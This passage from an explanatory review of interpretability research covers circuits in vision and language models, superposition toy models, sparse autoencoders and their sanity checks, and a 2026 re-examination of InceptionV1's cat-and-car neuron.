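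An even stronger test would be to find a feature in an artificial network first and then in an animal. Neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors to Olah and colleagues as a candidate, and researchers later reported cells of this kind in the visual cortex of mice. People had expected to find curve detectors in a classifier, but not high-low frequency detectors, which makes the match more impressive. However, these detectors belong to an early stage of vision, where any system that learns from natural scenes may have few good features to choose from. The match is much weaker evidence that networks share circuits for dog heads, and it provides no evidence about text.

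### From image circuits to transformer circuits

Reading weights by eye worked in InceptionV1 because a small grid of weights connects each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, and a picture can show what each neuron detects. In a transformer, a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 20 through the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Attention also connects tokens differently in each text. Rotation has no obvious counterpart in sentences, and Shah wondered in the Alignment Newsletter whether equivariance is common in all networks or specific to vision.

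Elhage and colleagues dealt with the first problem in 2021 by following whole paths through a model. Suppose one head writes to the stream with a matrix $W_O$, and a later head computes its keys from the stream with a matrix $W_K$. The product $W_KW_O$ describes the connection between them. A rotation $R$ of the stream's coordinates changes both matrices but cancels out of the product:

$$(W_KR^T)(RW_O)=W_KW_O.$$

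Their best-known finding, the *induction head*, needs such a connection. For example, a text might mention a Captain Orrick Velm and later contain "Orrick" again, where each name is one token. A head in an early layer copies information from every token to the one after it, so the vector for "Velm" also records that "Orrick" came before. At the second "Orrick", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Velm" and raises the probability that "Velm" comes next. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model having learned the name, and it works on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model with a single attention layer can't do it this way, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token.

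A circuit diagram for a curve detector holds for every image, but the connection in an induction head exists only when a text repeats itself, so researchers test such circuits by intervention. For example, they switch off the early head and check whether the later one still finds the right token. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this approach. Their program treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. It replaces what one node sends to another with the value from a contrasting input, removes the connection if the output hardly changes, and moves on to the next connection. The remaining connections form the circuit for that task. Attribution patching makes the search much faster by using approximations.

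But heads and MLP layers are large components, and the result doesn't show what information passes between them. The *attribution graphs* that Anthropic published in 2025 use features as the units again. The researchers build a replacement model, in which a sparse dictionary of features replaces the MLP neurons, and trace how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which help to produce "Austin". Exchanging the Texas features for those of another state changes the answer to that state's capital. Each graph covers only one prompt and describes the replacement model, with an extra term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. It also takes the attention weights as given.

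### Circuits in vision transformers

Researchers have since applied these methods to images again, where the first difficulty is the number of tokens. The prompts in circuit studies of language models are often a dozen words long, while a vision transformer processes hundreds of patches at once. A graph with separate nodes for every feature at every patch would be too large to compute or read. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* replaces the residual stream at each layer with sparse autoencoder features, averages over the patches and leaves out the attention modules. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, at a few seconds per image, but the resulting circuit no longer shows where in the image the features are active.

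To build a circuit, the program picks the features in the last layer that contribute most to the predicted class. It then picks the features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on down to the first layer. The estimates come from a version of attribution patching. The quality of a circuit $C$ is its *faithfulness*,

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the score of the class, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every feature removed. If the full model scores 10, the empty one 2 and the circuit 9, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, in percent, for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

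| Circuit made of | Labelled training | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The correction removes noise from the gradients and matters a great deal for CLIP. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also tested how strongly the features in a circuit influence each other, with weaker results. In the network trained with labels, switching off a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activations of its later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. So the circuits preserve the network's answer well, but much of the influence between their features would also appear in a random circuit.

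Features in the middle layers were also hard to name. The researchers annotated about 6,600 features by hand across the three models. Features in the early layers were mostly colours and lines, and those in the late layers were mostly objects. In the middle layers, the researchers found features for the narrow space between two objects and for vanishing points in perspective. People, including 16 participants from outside the field, rated features as easier to interpret than neurons in every layer, but their ratings were lowest in the middle layers.

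Images don't come with ready-made tasks, so Żukowska and colleagues defined one for each ImageNet category. With text, researchers can create a contrasting prompt by swapping one name in a sentence such as "Ana and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". In a photograph, the information about a zebra is spread over many patches, so the team cut out the object and used another program to fill the hole with plausible background. They could then remove connections that carried the same values with and without the zebra.

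In a vision transformer trained with labels, the resulting circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their category with fewer than 10% of the connections. At similar accuracy, they needed about a tenth as many connections as circuits found by the best approximate method from language models. The plain version of attribution patching did little better than removing connections at random. Accuracy was measured only on photographs of each circuit's own category, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would also score 100% on zebras. However, joining the circuits of two categories gave a working classifier for the pair without further training, which would not happen if each circuit gave the same answer to every image.

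Running the search again on other photographs of the same category gave a somewhat different circuit. The circuits' connections had an intersection over union between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the difference as redundancy, meaning the network has several ways to reach the same answer. It could also mean that the search selects some connections because of chance features of the photographs used.

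Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take the second possibility seriously. Their program runs any circuit search many times, each time on a random part of the example set, and keeps a component only if it appears in nearly all of the results. It leaves out the components on which the runs disagree. Let $p$ be the probability of dropping each example and $\tau$ the required share of votes. If someone changes $r$ examples, the runs in which all $r$ happen to be dropped stay the same, and those are a fraction $p^r$ of the total. The share of votes can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$, and a majority is certain to remain as long as

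$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, the limit is 5 examples. The price is that each run sees only about a tenth of the data.

In one case, the ordinary circuit for "African crocodile" included a neuron for birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs. The certified circuit dropped it and kept one for teeth. Anani and colleagues report up to 56% higher accuracy on unusual images with up to 41% fewer neurons, and circuits in GPT-2 with up to 80% fewer connections at the same or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only changes to a few examples. If every photograph showed a crocodile next to water, nearly every random subset would too, and a water neuron could pass the test.

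### The dispute over safety

People disagree about whether studying vision models helps AI safety in ways that studying language models doesn't. One argument against it is that the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as deception, occur in language models, where researchers can now study circuits directly. The recent methods for vision transformers also came from language models. The curve circuit took months of work for ten neurons, and Shah pointed out in 2021 that its 50,000 weights are far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

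However, mistakes in an explanation are easier to spot in images, as with the bird in the crocodile circuit. Instability also affects language models. Anani and colleagues cite work in which just paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuit found in a language model, and their remedy helped with both vision and language models. This is a reason to develop methods on images, though GPT-2 might have worked as well.

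If someone tapes a note with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as an iPod. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for such *typographic attacks* and suppressed the direction associated with the added text along those circuits. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The defence against text on a frame around the picture reduced accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Using random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection.

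It is less clear how much of the problem requires looking inside the model. Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP may well represent both the apple and the note, but the test forces it to choose one caption. He later passed on evidence that better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors.

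## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders

To read a circuit from its weights, a researcher has to know what each neuron stands for. InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is number 55 in layer mixed4e and therefore known as 4e:55, became the standard example of how this can fail. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that these images share no subtle property, because feature visualization showed separate things: the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. (A re-examination in October 2026 disputed this and proposed that the neuron responds to a V shape.)

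Neurons that respond to unrelated things are hard to label, and their connections to later neurons are also hard to interpret. Suppose a later neuron detects cars and receives input from 4e:55 with a weight of 0.5. The weight helps when the image shows a car, but a cat face that activates 4e:55 with a strength of 4 also adds 2 to the car neuron's sum. Something else has to cancel this, perhaps a negative weight from a neuron that responds only to cats. Neither weight makes sense alone, so the researcher has to follow every neuron that is active at the same time.

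Olah and colleagues also studied a car detector in layer mixed4c, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty telling them apart can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called the mixing superposition and guessed, from a circuit they had read by hand, that it leaves more neurons free for other features. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still tell which of the two is present.

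### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on features they had made up themselves, so they knew exactly what the network had to store. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values, each of which is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

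$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^Th+b)=\text{ReLU}(W^TWx+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants. Training reduces the squared differences between $x$ and $x'$, each multiplied by its feature's importance.

Take three features and $m=2$. In a plane only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so the most even arrangement of three puts them 120 degrees apart:

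$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^TW=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In these examples, $b$ is zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the product $W^TWx$ is (1, −½, −½). ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zeros, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. If only the first two features are active, both with a value of 1, the product is (½, ½, −1), and the output has each of them at half its original value. If all three are 1, they cancel and the output is zero.

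Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others. A network could store two features perfectly and always guess the average, $p$, for the third. Its expected squared error would be $p(1-p)$. The triangle makes no error when one feature is active, an error of ½ when two are, and an error of 3 when all three are. On average that gives

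$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12+p^3\cdot3=\tfrac32\,(p^2+p^3).$$

The two strategies are equally good at $p=\tfrac13$. At $p=0.5$ the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. At $p=0.01$ its error is about 65 times smaller, 0.00015 compared with 0.0099. Most features that a network might detect, such as a wok in a photograph, are rare.

ReLU is essential here. Without it, the network would reconstruct a single active feature as (1, −½, −½), an error of ½. For small $p$, the total expected error would be about 1.5$p$, more than the $p$ added by leaving a feature out. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the error.

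The trained networks behaved as this calculation suggests. With 20 features of decreasing importance and $m=5$, they stored only the five most important features when features were active all the time. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

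$W_i$ is column $i$ of $W$, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. In the triangle, each feature's share is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three shares add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at fractions such as ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons.

This may explain why a network can have both clean and mixed neurons. An important or frequent feature gets its own dimension, a less important one shares a dimension, and the rest are left out, with abrupt transitions between these outcomes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reached qualitatively similar results with a different toy model, in which many features got either a whole dimension or nothing. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to real networks and suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk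 of their model.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often observe polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half of a neuron's variance. Superposition is one of several hypotheses about why neurons are polysemantic. People often treat "polysemantic" and "in superposition" as synonyms, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes them.

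The simplest explanation is that the features are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and a rotation recovers them exactly. No rotation can separate the features in the triangle this way.

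A calculation may also need mixed quantities. A layer can multiply $x$ by $y$ using

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with groups of neurons that approximate the two squares. Some of these neurons respond when either $x$ or $y$ is large. A researcher who varies one input at a time would call them polysemantic, although the layer handles only two features.

Features might not be directions. If they were, scaling up all of a layer's activations should make the same features stronger. But researchers at the company Conjecture found that rescaling one layer of InceptionV1 changed what later layers represented. A network could also, in principle, memorize its data like a lookup table. And a neuron with one meaning can seem to have several if the observer doesn't know the concept. One reader of the essay gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer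 and also when two gases mix. The essay still predicts that superposition accounts for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, and it gives no demonstrated example of the alternatives in a real network.

Which remedy works depends on the cause. Many methods from an older field, disentangled representation learning, assume that the data depend on a small number of factors. These methods may undo a rotation, but they can't recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

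### From photographs to sparse autoencoders

In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field searched for a set of small patterns such that adding up just a few of them would reproduce any patch of a natural photograph. The set could contain more patterns than a patch has pixels. The search produced short edges and bars at various angles, much like the Gabor filters that describe cells in the visual cortex, though they hadn't specified edges. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe this method, *sparse coding*, as superposition under another name.

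*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the mathematical reason for using a search to read features back from a layer. If a single matrix multiplication has to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once. If the decoder instead searches for the sparsest combination that fits the layer's activations, a width roughly proportional to that number can be enough, apart from a logarithmic factor.

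A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a single layer of units called *latents*. For an activation vector $x$ from the network under study, it computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active latent. For language models, the dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many directions as $x$ has entries.

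The penalty also makes activations too small. If one latent with activation $z$ has to reproduce the value $v$, its loss is $(v-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=v-\lambda/2$. With $v=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the SAE returns 0.9. Some later designs limit the number of active latents directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero.

In 2021, a team that included Olshausen applied dictionary learning to transformers. Two years later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They found thousands of features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations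 of the layer they were trained on. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* then applied the method to the network where the problem had first come up. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, using 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. The photographs that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had found with sentences, so Gorton examined photographs from ten levels of activation.

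Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to artificial curves at angles that no neuron covered. Several neurons also contributed to more than one feature. One that earlier researchers had been unable to classify contributed to features for brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrasts and complicated stripe patterns. Another, which detected boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

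The clearest case was neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third feature was an error and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. The third feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the penalty influences which features an SAE finds.

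Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test. The main experiments also stop before mixed4e, so they don't decompose 4e:55. Gorton may have missed features even in the layers the experiments covered. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the channels with 5 by 5 filters, assuming that a feature stays within one filter size. In a later SAE for the whole layer, even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in those channels.

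*PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) also splits polysemantic neurons, but it uses the circuits that lead to them instead of a dictionary. If photographs of cats and cars activate a neuron through different neurons in the layer below, they can be sorted by circuit. In a comparison of the resulting feature visualizations using CLIP, this approach separated the meanings better than methods based on neuron activations.

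### Scores from random networks and random dictionaries

An SAE always returns a dictionary, whether or not the network contains the features listed in it. Heap and colleagues therefore applied the test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge which words in a text activated that latent. The scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models in many settings, particularly for the largest model. The test was not trivially easy, since scores fell nearly to chance in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it occurred.

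A random network scores well because it gives every token a characteristic vector. A latent can respond to the vector for *river*, for example, and "responds to the word *river*" is then an accurate explanation. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models, while latents in random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. SAEs did find something different in trained models, but the usual score did not reflect the difference.

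Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version had fixed random directions in its dictionary. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated a latent. In a third, the dictionary directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The table compares these baselines with a fully trained SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

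| Test | Trained SAE | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a random direction and $f$ is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction $0.8r+0.6f$ satisfies the limit and still has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The other two baselines don't allow this, but training still adjusts everything in them that isn't fixed. The scores therefore show that an SAE can do well on these tests with largely random directions, not that SAEs learn nothing.

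Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data, where they could compare the learned directions with the true ones. The data contained 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a true direction as found if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, one widely used type of SAE explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE found 43% and three other designs found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features. Accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

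### Missing words and unstable dictionaries

The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. Shi and colleagues describe a case called *absorption*. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $w_2$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" then produces the activation $w_1+w_2$. An SAE that has learned the two directions uses two latents with an activation of 1 each, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. Another SAE could give its second latent the direction $w_1+w_2$ and keep the first one silent for this word. Its reconstruction is just as exact, and the penalty is only $\lambda$. (If directions must have length 1, the penalty is $\sqrt2\lambda$, still less than $2\lambda$.)

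David Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S didn't activate on "short". A latent for the word itself activated instead. Switching off that latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Anyone using the S latent to detect words beginning with S would have missed "short", and a list of the latent's strongest activations wouldn't have revealed the gap.

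The number of latents also affects what an SAE finds. In artificial data with two true features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Adding latents can therefore split a feature into pieces that have no separate role in the network.

Another problem is that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different directions if they start from different random numbers. How much they differ varies. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents, 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns, but together they occupied a similar subspace in each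 run, so the SAEs may be using different directions to describe much the same subspace.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed building each dictionary direction for vision models as a weighted average of real activations, and reported much more consistent dictionaries across training runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced this consistency to the runs all starting from the same dictionary. When the starting dictionaries were chosen independently, using weighted averages gave no advantage in their experiments.

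### Simple baselines and the case for SAEs

SAEs have simpler competitors for many practical purposes. *AxBench* (2025) compared them with prompting, finetuning, probes and the difference vectors often used for steering. SAEs were not competitive at steering a model towards a concept or at detecting one. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in conditions that might have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. On average, classifiers based on SAE latents still did worse than ordinary logistic regression in each condition, although they did better on some individual datasets.

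The strongest evidence in favour comes from tasks where researchers know what the network has to represent. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that had learned chess from lists of moves, and tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.85, while SAEs trained on a random transformer scored 0.01. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the available information. Heap and colleagues object that chess may be unlike language, because useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare.

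Trained dictionaries also did markedly better than one with random directions in an experiment on GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the researchers tried to change its answer by editing only a few latents. Korznikov and colleagues' test of changing facts was less demanding, and in two other layers where they ran it, trained and random SAEs both scored about 0.5. Part of the criticism therefore applies to the tests. An audit by Chanin (2026) found that two common benchmark scores could get worse as an SAE trained, and that one of them ranked a dictionary with perfectly correct features below 11 of 35 trained ones.

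Shi and colleagues conclude that these failures are problems with the method and don't refute superposition. Absorption, for example, occurs even when the true directions are at right angles. They recommend choosing a test that suits each claim about a feature, such as intervening on the feature to test whether the network uses it.

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, and that part can matter. Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study an 18-layer language model and found that 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through error terms, which represent what the features leave unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

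Explained variance is a poor measure of how serious such a gap is. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built directions from a language model's sensitivity to its own activations, without training an SAE. Combinations of 16 such directions captured only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's vector. When the researchers swapped this part of the vector for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The models are not public, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

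SAEs still have one advantage over probes and difference vectors because they don't require anyone to name the concept first. In vision transformers, for instance, they found the features for the narrow space between two objects, a concept for which few researchers would have thought to collect labelled photographs.

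## The 2026 re-examination of the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata helped make neuron 4e:55 the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, but he has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, and claimed that people can now understand most neurons in modern language models without first training an SAE. By then he worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He calls the 26,000-word essay an informal working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed.

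### A detector of V shapes

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the grid of cats and cars that activate 4e:55 before he asked what single thing the pictures might have in common. Within seconds he had an answer, a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point. The neuron fires for other things with this outline. IBTimes UK lists fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. The neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, and round shapes lower its activation.

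The inhibition is useful evidence because it would be surprising in a neuron that simply responds to cats and cars. A detector of pointed outlines might well need it, just as the large curve detectors need inhibition from small curves that face the wrong way.

A label found after looking at the pictures is weak evidence, since almost any collection has something in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this, although it was meant to support Cammarata's approach. The post describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then explains that Italy produces all of them. Other countries do too, so a different reader could have picked one of those.

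The label becomes informative when someone uses it to predict which new images will activate the neuron. Someone guessing at random on ten photographs, with an even chance on each, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Ordinary photographs of cats and cars would confirm both the old label and the new one, so a good test needs pointed objects that are neither cats nor cars, and cats or cars photographed so that no V is visible.

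The pool table and the bullet train are suitable tests of the label, but they count as successful predictions only if Cammarata named them before he saw their activations. If he found them among the images that activate the neuron, they helped shape the label and can't also confirm it. The dobermann is less convincing because the breed has a long, tapering muzzle, so a person told to look for V shapes could easily have expected the neuron to fire. The label also has to account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues listed in 2020.

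Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, whose shared feature is the V shape. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron responds to any V shape. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than a plain drawing with the same outline, the fur or eyes contribute something the V doesn't explain. Researchers could measure this with artificial images, as they did for the curve detectors.

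4e:55 is apparently one of many such neurons. Cammarata counts more than a hundred in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He advises trying to describe a puzzling neuron without using groups of nouns.

Cammarata also rejects the other famous example from 2020, the car detector whose signal spreads over several dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, and that the spread is ordinary generalization. For instance, a neuron for left-facing dogs could also be useful for left-facing cars. This was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

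The last layer of InceptionV1 was a bigger obstacle, since almost none of its neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames this mainly on the architecture, which in his view made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with later improvements that engineers had designed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. (Bau and colleagues had found the opposite effect when they added batch normalization to AlexNet.)

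Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons covered specific kinds. This is stronger evidence against superposition than the V shape, because a network with too few neurons should be most likely to combine unrelated features. However, "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement, and the result comes from the improved network. For the original, he relies on retraining the old architecture and following its least legible neurons, which had spread to related features in a way he considered reasonable.

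### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls this kind of growth *recursive generalization*. A neuron first learns to respond to one thing, then to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", which contains them, and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responds to a string of letters and an unrelated phrase about home improvement. The idea goes back to a subsection of a 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons that Cammarata co-wrote, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

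Superposition also allows a neuron to respond to things that look unrelated, but for a different reason. In the toy model, features can share dimensions with little interference because they rarely occur together. Many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher can learn very little from the one that occurred. Under recursive generalization, the pairing reflects a similarity that the network found during training, which a researcher can look for.

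The search can turn up connections that aren't obvious. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly fired on "pr". It also fired on some Bengali text and on strings of Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

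He lists superposition as only one of five reasons why a neuron may look polysemantic. Two of the others lie with the researchers, who may have poor tools or write poor explanations. The network may also have learned badly, or the neuron may have branched out through recursive generalization.

Recursive generalization can explain too much, because a few steps can lead to almost anything. If every word or image has 20 close relatives, three steps lead to as many as 8,000 different things. A researcher who allows three steps when looking at a fully trained neuron will probably find a path between any two of its meanings. The "diy" example is convincing because Cammarata could follow the order in which the responses appeared. Without that history, a researcher who gives the same explanation for a trained neuron is only labeling its responses after the fact.

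### How many neurons are readable

The low estimate of how many neurons people can read came from a method that Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at every token, and had it write a short explanation. Then GPT-4 received only this explanation and some text, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The score depended on how closely the estimates followed the real activations. One way to express this is the share of variance explained,

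$$1-\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the estimate and $\bar a$ is the average activation. The 5,203 explanations above one half that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions cover 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, which matches the figure Cammarata gives for the project's most generous measure.

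His new audits test whether a neuron has one main job, and a neuron can pass this test but fail the old one. Suppose that over 100 tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 at one mention of the *Titanic*, 2 at 40 tokens about ships and travel, and 0 elsewhere. An estimate based on the explanation "the *Titanic*" would be 10 at that mention and 0 at every other token. The squared errors add up to 40 × 4 = 160, and the squared deviations of the activations from their mean add up to 179, so the explanation captures only 11% of the variance. An auditor who looks at the strongest activation would still say the neuron has one main job, with a few related offshoots.

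| Audit | Unit | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neuron | explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026, sample of 500 | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | pole | one main job, often with small offshoots | about 90% |

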